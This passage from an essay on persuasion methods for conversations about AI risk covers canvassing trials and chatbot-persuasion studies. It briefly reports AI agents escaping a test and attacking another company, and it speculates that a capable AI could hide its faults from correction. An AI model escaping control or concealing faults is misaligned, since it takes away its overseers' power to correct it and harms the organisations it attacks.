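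The last step is to ask whether the reason is reliable, meaning whether reasons like it usually lead to true beliefs. Suppose someone is 9 out of 10 sure that AI will wipe out humanity, mainly because they found a video about it completely convincing. The questioner might ask whether any other video had ever convinced them of something false. If someone is equally sure that AI is harmless because earlier fears about technology came to nothing, the questioner could ask how many such fears they have looked into and whether any came true.

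In theory, the method should work because people come prepared to defend their conclusions but have seldom thought about how they reached them. They should therefore resist questions about their reasoning less than attacks on their conclusions. They can also find the weak point themselves, without losing an argument to anyone.

### How the methods differ

| | Deep canvassing | Motivational interviewing | Street epistemology |
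|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the arguments | Mostly the listener, through stories, though the canvasser adds some near the end | The listener, with information from the counsellor if the listener agrees to hear it | The listener, while the questioner asks how well they hold up |
| Whether the speaker discloses a view | Yes, usually late in the conversation | Seldom in words, though the setting often makes it obvious | Often only when asked |
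| What counts as success | The listener's attitude moves towards the canvasser's and stays there | The listener resolves the ambivalence and changes their behaviour | The listener's confidence matches their reasons better, whether it rises, falls or stays put |

These goals roughly match three of the possible aims of a conversation about AI risk. Street epistemology suits a speaker who wants to help someone reason, deep canvassing suits one who wants to change a view, and motivational interviewing suits one who wants to prompt action. The match is loose because campaigners also use deep canvassing to prompt action. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer describes canvassers who tell a story about someone they love and connect it to the importance of voting.

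If a speaker asks street epistemology's questions hoping to make the listener more worried about AI, they are canvassing and should admit that they have a view, as canvassers do.

### An invented conversation with a sceptical relative

In this invented conversation, Ruth is worried about AI. Her uncle Alan, a retired railway signalling engineer, thinks the danger is hype and has just groaned at a news item about it.

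Ruth begins by asking permission, as in motivational interviewing, and says where she stands. "Can I ask what you make of all that? I'm quite worried about it, so I'm not neutral." Alan shrugs. "Ask away. It's a word predictor that's been oversold." She then asks an open question, also a motivational interviewing technique. "What do you think it won't be able to do?" "Want anything," he says. "It does its job, and if it doesn't, someone pulls the plug."

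Ruth offers a reflection, another technique from motivational interviewing. "So even if it went wrong, you'd expect people to be able to stop it." "Of course," says Alan. "They'd see it going wrong." She then defines the claim and asks Alan to rate his confidence, the opening steps of street epistemology. "When I talk about losing control, I mean an AI that nobody can switch off or correct. How sure are you that we won't get one in the next thirty years, from 0 to 10?" "Nine," he says.

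"What's the main reason it's a nine?" asks Ruth, still following street epistemology. "Somebody always notices," says Alan. "In forty years I never came across a fault that nobody found." His answer draws on his own life, so she switches to deep canvassing and asks for the story. "What was the worst fault?" "A relay stuck," he says, "and a signal showed green with a train still on the line. The driver behind saw the train and stopped in time. We'd replaced every relay of that type within a month."

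Ruth gives an affirmation from motivational interviewing, then tells her own story, as a deep canvasser would. "That was quick work. It bothered me when those OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July and hacked another company. OpenAI didn't know until the other company told them." Alan shakes his head. "But the other company noticed, and people stopped it. That's like my relay again, a fault that somebody caught."

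"You're right," says Ruth. "It shows that they can get out, but not that nobody could stop them afterwards, and I've been treating it as if it showed both." This concession isn't part of any of the three methods. She then returns to street epistemology and asks whether his reason is reliable: "How would you have known about a fault that nobody found?" Alan laughs. "I wouldn't. But if it was a bad one, there'd have been a crash, and we'd all have known about that."

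Ruth finishes by summarizing Alan's view, as in motivational interviewing, and asking for his rating again, as in deep canvassing. "So a serious fault shows itself sooner or later, and you'd expect smaller accidents before a big one. Is it still a nine?" "Still a nine," says Alan. "Show me one that got out and they couldn't stop it, and I'll come down."

A deep canvasser would record no change. A street epistemologist would be fairly pleased, because Alan has given up a poor reason (nobody can count undetected faults), replaced it with a better one, and named the evidence that would lower his confidence. The standards of motivational interviewing don't apply, because he was never trying to decide what to do. Ruth has also learned that her favourite example proves less than she thought.

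Her question about undiscovered faults is the riskiest one in the conversation. She had noticed the flaw before she asked, so the question was partly an argument, and Alan could have taken it as a trap if he had been less relaxed. She had just conceded a point of her own, which helped.

The two of them still disagree about whether a small accident would come first, and more listening would not settle it. A worried person might say that, unlike a relay, a capable AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. Alan could reply that AIs would have to learn to hide things, and that people would catch the early, clumsy attempts.

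### Where the methods may not carry over

Campaigners built deep canvassing to reduce prejudice, a subject on which almost everyone has relevant experience, since most people have felt judged or needed kindness. In the immigration experiment by Kalla and Broockman, canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion when they needed it. They recorded that 77% of the voters they reached for the full conversation told a personal story. Even on this subject, finding the right question took about six weeks of trying out scripts. Asking about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else seemed to produce less understanding of immigrants' lives.

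Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a speaker has to look for a similar experience, such as a machine that failed or an automated decision that nobody could reverse. But such experiences can support different conclusions. Alan's relay supported his own view. A story about being unfairly refused a bank loan might support stronger consumer law without changing the listener's view of human extinction.

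Listeners may not need a story of their own. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman 2023) reports that conversations worked just as well when canvassers didn't ask voters about a parallel experience of their own. Hearing about the experience of someone in the group concerned was enough. This removes one obstacle to using the method for AI risk. The larger obstacle is that the story still has to come from someone with first-hand experience. People harmed by existing AI systems can tell such stories, but about much smaller harms.

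The self-image explanation may not fit either. Voters who dislike immigrants may worry that changing their minds would make them look like bad people. Most people who doubt AI risk have no comparable worry. If their doubts are about facts, a kind listener will make the conversation more pleasant but won't change those doubts. Self-image could matter more if AI risk becomes a partisan issue, and YouGov's polling already shows American liberals growing more worried while conservatives' level of worry stays about the same.

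Stories also have a drawback when the dispute is about facts, because they persuade partly by discouraging people from arguing back. A transgender neighbour's story is good evidence of how that neighbour gets treated, but the story of how someone became frightened of AI is evidence mainly about that person. Listeners ought to argue back when the question is whether people will be able to control future AI systems.

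Climate change may be a closer comparison to AI risk than prejudice is, since it also involves technical forecasts and partly future harm. The Commons Social Change Library's *Deep Canvassing Scripts and Examples* includes an interview with the director of the West Kootenay EcoSociety, a Canadian environmental group that tried more than 60 scripts while adapting deep canvassing to climate change. Adapting it to AI risk may be harder, since climate campaigners can ask people about familiar harms such as floods and fires.

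Motivational interviewing has a different limitation. Drinkers know best why they might want to drink less, so it makes sense for a counsellor to draw the reasons out of them. Non-specialists have no such authority on whether an AI could copy itself to another computer. FPM's principle that change must originate with the patient is therefore a poor rule for questions of fact, though it suits personal decisions. The counsellor and patient also usually agree that better health is worth having, while a speaker and a sceptic disagree about whether there is a problem at all.

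The method fits better when the listener already believes in the risk but is ambivalent about acting on it. Someone might think AI threatens human survival, feel they ought to write to their representative, and suspect the letter would be a waste of time. The speaker can then ask "What makes you think about writing?" and "What puts you off?" as real questions about the listener's own behaviour. The speaker should be ready to hear good reasons for not writing.

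Street epistemology needs the least adapting, because its subject is whatever the person believes. Its weakness is that questions can't supply facts the listener lacks. Beliefs about technical subjects also often rest mainly on trust in somebody else, so the last step becomes a question about how to choose experts, which the speaker may answer no better than the listener. A speaker who is worried because Geoffrey Hinton is worried should be prepared to explain why Hinton is a better guide than the experts who disagree with him.

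### What speakers use instead of a personal story

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of "self-referential anchors" as one of the barriers that keep people from engaging with talk of extinction. This means the listener can't find anything in it about their own life.

In its guide, the Center for AI Safety suggests that speakers tell the story of how they came to the issue, whether through an article, a warning from experts, or a first conversation with ChatGPT, as long as the story is genuine. Deep canvassers do something similar when they explain how they reached their position. An honest story also lets listeners judge how good the speaker's grounds are, which they are entitled to know. For example, a speaker who spent a year looking for the flaw in the argument has a more impressive basis for concern than one who read a single book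 and couldn't sleep.

The guide also suggests beginning with the listener's own worries. It says a fear of unemployment is often a fear of losing control over one's life, and links this to humanity losing control to AI. It similarly links bias to AIs that fail to learn what people want, and misinformation to AIs that deceive. These links may help a listener see why the speaker cares, but they can also attribute the speaker's worry to the listener. Someone who fears losing a job may simply need the wages. Reflecting the worry back and then pausing gives them a chance to say so.

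*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a 2026 post by a New York canvasser for Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress. The canvasser, who had spent about 160 hours persuading voters for various campaigns, used lines such as "we could lose control over it" and summed up the approach as "I am alarmed, do you share in my alarm?" The year before, the canvasser had heard people call AI a word predictor or a bubble, and so had expected voters to be much less receptive than they were.

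Sharing alarm takes no personal story, but it can hide a misunderstanding. One reader of the post pointed out that most anger about AI concerns its use by companies, governments and employers. Ordinary people don't control these institutions, so the reader argued that this is what "loss of control" means to them, and that an AI taking over the world may not cross their minds. The canvasser replied that political allies need to want the same thing but don't need to share beliefs. That is reasonable for someone collecting votes, but a speaker who wants to know what a friend thinks about AI risk has to find out which kind of control the friend means. Establishing exactly what the claim is, as street epistemologists do, takes one question.

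*Get Involved*, a guide for volunteers who hand out information about AI safety, uses neither stories nor shared alarm. If someone is sceptical, the volunteer replies, "That's reasonable. I'm not here to convince you," and explains that the point is to let people know the issue exists. Volunteers don't debate or improvise statistics, and they don't have to believe in the risk themselves. They write down people's questions so that later volunteers can answer them better. This approach is probably wise at a stall, where a stranger has two minutes and no reason to trust the volunteer. With a friend or relative, the same reply would end the conversation at the first sign of disagreement, when the speaker could instead ask about the reasons for the doubt.

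## Whether a non-confrontational manner changes more minds

Deep canvassers, motivational interviewers and street epistemologists all assume that people change their minds more readily when nobody is trying to defeat them. This idea is more popular than the evidence warrants. Conversations that combined a gentle manner with personal stories reduced prejudice modestly, and the reduction lasted for months. But when researchers tested the components separately, they detected no added persuasion from listening or warmth. Most of the effect seemed to come from what the speaker told the listener.

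### The deep canvassing trials

The first famous result, published in the journal Science in 2014, was fraudulent. The study suggested that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on people's opinions about gay marriage. Broockman and Kalla uncovered problems when they tried to repeat it, and the journal withdrew the paper after its first author admitted falsifying details of the work, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial in Miami, on prejudice against transgender people, with canvassers from the same organisation.

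For that trial, published as *Durably reducing transphobia*, the researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 who answered to a deep canvass or to a conversation about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of them at their doors. The researchers emailed follow-up surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. They hid the questions about transgender people among dozens of others so that people would be less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

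One conversation of about ten minutes raised people's warmth towards transgender people by roughly 10 points on a survey scale called a feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Three months later, the people who had this conversation were still more accepting than the recycling group. The conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

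The effect on support for the local anti-discrimination law was less clear. In the first two follow-ups, the canvassed group supported it no more than the recycling group did. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, whereas the canvassers had explained it to everyone they talked to. They put this guess on record before the six-week survey and added a definition to the question. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups but didn't close the gap between them, and a gap of 0.30 remained at three months. The last two results are statistically significant only on the more lenient, one-sided test.

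The Miami trial shows that deep canvassing works better than talking about recycling, but it can't show which part of the conversation caused the difference, or whether a blunter speaker would have done as well.

### What happened without the stories

Kalla and Broockman studied the first of these questions in autumn 2018, through conversations with voters in Tennessee and California about unauthorised immigrants. One group got a full deep canvass, and another got a shorter version that left out the exchange of stories but kept the corrections and arguments that followed. A control group had a one-minute chat about something else. Canvassers reached 2,374 people during an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants.

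The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys about a week, a month and four and a half months later. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. On average, people in the control group strongly supported 29% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, and people in the full-conversation group supported 33% strongly. These figures include voters who opened the door and then declined to talk. For those who started the conversation, the estimated shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

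The abbreviated conversation had an effect of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant. This is the strongest evidence for a gentle approach, but it has two weaknesses.

The full conversation averaged 11 minutes and the abbreviated one 5, so voters may have responded to the extra time. Kalla and Broockman reply that a longer conversation was no more effective in another of their experiments, and that adding arguments to lengthen the abbreviated conversation would have introduced a new difference between the groups. Both points are fair, but the other experiment compared conversations of 10.5 and 7.7 minutes, both of which included a story, so five minutes may still be too short.

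The other weakness matters more for anyone deciding how to talk to a relative. The experiment did not test a hostile manner, since the abbreviated group also had a civil conversation, with some talking points in it. It also removed the stories together with the non-judgmental listening that accompanied them, so it shows that the combination matters but not which part does.

In the other experiment, conducted in four cities in 2016, canvassers showed voters a video in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's restroom, until other customers intervened. Some canvassers also exchanged personal stories with the voter, while others only showed and discussed the video. Both versions shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effects lasted at least a month. Given the margin of error, one version may still have worked better than the other,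 but a stranger's story on a phone screen was clearly enough to have some effect. In a third experiment, telephone calls averaging under seven minutes shifted attitudes by 0.04 standard deviations.

These effects are all at most half the size of the one in Miami, where the comparable figure was 0.16. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a drop because the organisations running the later conversations had less experience. Someone trying deep canvassing for the first time with a relative can probably expect results closer to those of the later trials than to Miami's.

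### Listening and storytelling, tested separately

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, separated the effects of storytelling and listening. Trained professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly and independently assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening, so participants got both, only one or neither. The researchers measured attitudes straight afterwards and again five weeks later.

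The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change lasted. Listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think harder about the subject, which is the route to lasting change according to many theories of persuasion. But the story was just as persuasive when the canvasser didn't listen especially well.

Two of the four researchers, Broockman and Kalla, had earlier argued that non-judgmental listening lowers people's defences, so this result went against their theory. The result also fits Kalla and Broockman's 2023 finding that listeners don't need to tell a story of their own. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* concludes that what a speaker says may matter more than how empathetically they say it.

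The trial leaves some room for the opposite view. Its participants had already agreed to a video call, so it could not test whether listening helps by making people more willing to talk. A canvasser who listens less well is also not necessarily rude. The persuasive content was a story, which people find hard to argue with, and listening might help more when the speaker has to present an argument.

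### Facts, warmth and debate in conversations with a chatbot

Deep canvassers tend to doubt that facts persuade people, at least as an opening. Eboni Taggart, the training manager at the Deep Canvass Institute, told the news site Common Dreams that statistics and talking points shut people down and matter only once the canvasser understands the person's point of view. If she is right, an argument full of evidence should fail with people who hold a belief firmly, especially if they see the conversation as a contest.

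Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used AI to test something close to this with 1,290 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot turned the description into a single statement. The participant rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that argued against it, and rated it again. Initial ratings averaged about 82. The researchers varied one feature of the conversation at a time.

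| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

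Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the standard one. However, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. For the debate version, the plausible range runs from 3.6 points worse than the standard conversation to 4.9 points better. Calling the conversation a debate could therefore have reduced the effect by a third without the study detecting it.

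The debate version was also only mildly confrontational. The researchers changed how they described the exchange to participants but kept the AI's side of it the same. Even in the "debate", the AI patiently answered each point, unlike a relative who interrupts and rolls his eyes. The result suggests that people can tolerate open disagreement, but the study didn't test how they respond to contempt.

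The results on warmth are more informative. When the researchers told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or to be brief, it did much less to build rapport but kept most of its evidence, and belief fell about as much as in the standard conversation. When they took away its evidence, the AI was just as friendly as in the standard conversation and used far more stories and analogies, but belief fell only about a third as much. Across all the conversations, people changed their minds more when the AI used more evidence and sources, but not when it used more rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. This is only a correlation, and it relies on another AI's ratings of what the first one wrote. Most participants who changed their minds also credited the facts and logic, though people don't always know what persuaded them.

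Most of the effect remained even without a back-and-forth conversation. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the participant's own reasons but gave no chance to reply, and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Relative to the unrelated chat, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to all of it.

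These findings seem to contradict the doorstep trial in which talking points had no effect until canvassers added stories. One explanation is that the beliefs differ. Prejudice is largely a feeling about a group of people, which a story can change, whereas "the moon landing was faked" is a claim that evidence can contradict. Another is that the canvassers corrected common misconceptions, while the AI answered the reasons each person had just given. The stories differ too, because an AI has no friend who was undocumented and can offer only analogies and other people's experiences. No experiment has yet tested these explanations against each other.

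AI risk is closer to a conspiracy theory than to a prejudice in that much of the disagreement is about facts. Unlike both, it has well-informed people on each side. The AI could tell a moon-landing sceptic that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out, but nobody has a fact like that about what a future AI will do. The conspiracy results show that relevant evidence can change minds without much warmth, but they can't establish how much evidence a speaker on AI risk has to offer.

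### Skilled persuaders and the number of claims

People might still be better than chatbots at using stories and listening. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged typed messages with a randomly assigned persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

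| Persuader | Number of people | Immediate effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The AI systems achieved about 13 points, more than any of the groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they stood to win cash prizes. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

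The debaters, who are trained to win arguments, did at least as well as canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. This comparison is weak evidence, because the canvassers were fundraisers rather than deep canvassers, they were typing instead of talking, and the two groups' margins of error overlap.

A more direct comparison comes from the human persuaders' own accounts of their approach. In 71% of the human conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, on the other person's values, or on open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own strategy, and may have done so in response to how the conversation was going. Someone who meets stubborn resistance might put the facts aside and start asking questions, which would make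 questions look less effective than they are. The persuaders may also have described their approach inconsistently, since one person might count typing "I hear you" as reflective listening and another might not. The finding is evidence against a large advantage for gentle methods, but much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated this slower AI's arguments weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell too, but only about half as much.

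Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But this compares group averages, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways. The number of claims also doesn't seem to be all that matters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims from roughly three per conversation to between four and five, without a clear gain in persuasion. The coached debaters were about as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made more than twice as many claims. In the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, the brief version of the AI made a third fewer claims than the standard one and did no worse. A few claims that answer the listener's reasons may persuade more than a long list.

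Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making many claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Only the first two are good reasons to change one's mind, and the data can't separate them from the third.

Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and were just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot. Listeners seemed almost unable to tell the difference, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up. A speaker therefore can't rely on a listener's reaction, including agreement, to judge whether what they said about AI was accurate.

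The fourth experiment measured action. After a typed conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for this charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. An AI that described what a donation achieves increased them by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so this result can't be attributed to information alone. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action. This is another reason not to assume that what changes beliefs also changes behaviour.

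All of these are immediate effects, and most of them had faded by the time the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026.

### What a gentle manner may still achieve

A listener can like the speaker more, want to talk again, or become more open to being wrong without believing anything new about AI. The evidence that manner matters is better for these outcomes than for persuasion. In the trial by Santoro and colleagues, people thought better of the canvasser when the canvasser listened to them. That goodwill is of no use to strangers once their video call ends, but between friends it may determine whether they have another conversation.

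Suppose a blunt talk shifts a friend's view by 8 points but makes the subject unwelcome from then on, while a gentle talk shifts it by 6 points and leads to two more conversations. The gentle approach produces the larger total shift if the later conversations add more than 2 points in total. These numbers are hypothetical, and none of these trials measured whether people agreed to talk to the same person again. But a manner that adds nothing within a single conversation could still matter over a year.

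Questions may also make people more willing to reconsider in general. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to one of two conversations with an AI. In one, the AI explained intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong, and asked Socratic questions about when it is useful. The other conversation was equally long but about an unrelated subject. The first group's score on a seven-point humility scale rose 0.19 points more than the other group's, and the difference was the same two weeks later. About 14.5% of the first group improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the second.

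This experiment comes closer than the others to testing street epistemology, but it is still not a close match. The AI taught participants about humility before they answered a questionnaire on how humble they were, so some of them may have given the answer they had just been taught to value. Nobody checked whether they became more willing to revise a particular belief. Even if they did, a humbler listener could become less worried about AI as easily as more worried, so this approach would suit a speaker who wants to help someone reason rather than win them over.

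These trials compared warm conversations with ordinary ones, or a friendly label with a competitive one, and none included an unpleasant speaker. Kalla and Broockman give an example of what contempt might do. In 2016 Hillary Clinton called many of Donald Trump's supporters a "basket of deplorables", and Trump's campaign repeated the remark in its ads so that wavering supporters would feel insulted. The campaign evidently thought the insult would keep them on its side, but that belief is not a measured effect. The risk of driving people away is probably reason enough to stay civil, and people deserve civility anyway. The trials cast doubt on the hope that extra gentleness will persuade someone when the speaker has little to tell them.

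### Whether the results apply to friends

Everyone in these experiments talked to a stranger or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts, and they cite research in which messages between friends were unusually effective at getting people to vote. But reminding a friend to vote is easier than changing what they believe. A friend still has some advantages over a canvasser, because the listener already knows whether the friend tends to exaggerate and can come back a week later to ask about something that didn't make sense.

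Being close to someone can also make it harder to persuade them, because a person who admits a mistake to a friend or relative may be reminded of it for years, which is unlikely with a stranger. It is plausible, though untested, that manner matters more in that situation than it did in the trials, because a gentle speaker makes the admission less embarrassing.

Some of the persuaders were chatbots, but this may matter less than it seems. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same kind of conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. They conclude that people might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Most people can't do that on every subject that comes up. The debaters in the typed conversations wrote only about 54 words every minute and a half. People talk much faster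 than they type, so a well-informed friend speaking in person could cover more than the debaters did, although the listener would have less time to examine each claim.

A friend can make up for knowing less by knowing the listener. The AI's single message worked well without any conversation because it answered reasons the participant had already written down. In ordinary conversation, the speaker has to ask what the listener doubts and pay attention to the answer. Listening may not persuade anyone by itself, but without it the speaker is likely to offer good evidence against a reason the listener never held.

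## Choosing what to say about AI risk

If information persuades people more reliably than warmth does, a speaker has to decide which information to offer. The Center for AI Safety gives advice on this in the guide discussed earlier and in a shorter version, *How to Talk About AI Safety*. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with extinction from AI, covers many of the same points in *Talking to friends and the public*. Both organisations want the public to press for safeguards, and so do several of the researchers who have run experiments on messages about AI risk. The researchers' goal doesn't make their results wrong, but it helps explain why they measure whether a message raises concern and not whether the concern is justified.

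### Extinction or nearer harms

Both guides suggest starting with something the listener already cares about. The Center for AI Safety recommends starting from the common wish for technology to work as intended, since nobody wants a car that blows up. ControlAI recommends starting with what AI can do today, then moving to problems people already worry about, and then to the longer-term danger. In both cases the listener eventually hears about extinction. Some researchers think public campaigns should lead with harms other than extinction.

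Much of this advice is based on an experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

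Forcing people to choose separates messages that they might otherwise all rate highly, but it produces only relative scores. If all 18 messages had made people eager to act, one theme would still have come last. The test also had no control group, so it can't show that talk of extinction fails to move people, only that they found it less compelling than talk of jobs. Each theme's score also depends on just three one-sentence messages. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

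Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also protect against catastrophe. They think the topic of extinction did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has directly tested these explanations in the case of AI.

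Extinction also came last in a British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports that the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores compare the harms with one another, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Job losses had only a middling score here, and the American test had no environmental messages, so the two studies don't show that any one nearer-term harm works on everybody.

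The post also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a small-town petition against a data center in Pennsylvania, which got more than 1,800 signatures. This is weak evidence about extinction as a message, because signing a petition takes a minute and the townspeople had a realistic chance of changing a local decision. The post's claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years is also doubtful. It credits the figures to the Seismic Foundation, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, describe concern as steady at around 60%.

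Talking about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about other harms from AI. The same post describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 Pulse survey, people tended to agree that AI poses a significant danger, but also with a position labelled "Ethics over speculation".

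However, AI has to compete with other issues. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important. People who say this may accept that the risk exists, so more evidence for it may not address their objection.

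The two tests that put extinction last took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the attack may have made the danger easier to believe. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions to what they hear. Engagious ran its first round in late July with conservative and liberal men and women, using a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, in August, the script described the attack instead. Engagious says this had a sizable persuasive effect and that catastrophe no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

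That is a useful clue, but Engagious doesn't say how large the effect was, and there was no control group. The August script also differed in other ways. It included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and a claim that AI is dehumanising replaced one that AI makes people dumber. Both scripts moved from present problems to future ones, so the tests can't show whether this order works better than starting with extinction.

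Another way to make a distant danger feel closer is to tell a story about how it would affect the listener's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write such stories, and tested it on cuts to American science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Some participants spent about six minutes using the system to write about how the issue might affect them, for instance if the cuts meant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. Others read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

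Writing a personal story made both issues feel closer than the expert-written story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it raised support for the relevant policies by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, it had no detectable effect on support for science funding. Feeling closer to a danger therefore doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. Neither experiment was about AI risk, where people disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen at all. A vivid story about the listener's family is no evidence either way, so a speaker who tells one should make clear that it is imaginary.

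### Whether starting with nearer harms is evasive

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to open with other concerns. Transformer quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that people's present worries don't mean "that they don't believe in Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, calls the nearer harms "side roads" to the same destination. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction. Data center bans and child safety laws can attract support without making AI any easier to control.

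*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* answers Leicht's worry with a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had promoted to her, and the resulting Online Safety Act covered far more than her case. The post argues that testing, incident reporting and independent oversight could also serve more than one purpose. By its own account, its least proven claim is that these measures overlap with rules for the most advanced AI.

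Nate Soares argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He is president of MIRI, which has turned to warning the public about superintelligence. He argues that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful too. He also thinks people become suspicious when speakers raise other concerns in place of their real one. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. Soares thinks politicians doubted that anyone who expected AI to kill everyone would ask for annual reports, so they looked for another motive and concluded that established companies wanted to keep out competitors. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version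 might have passed. Soares concedes that the evidence fitted both views.

He also recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years. The guests had tried to sound reasonable, and as a result sounded less worried than the official they hoped to inform.

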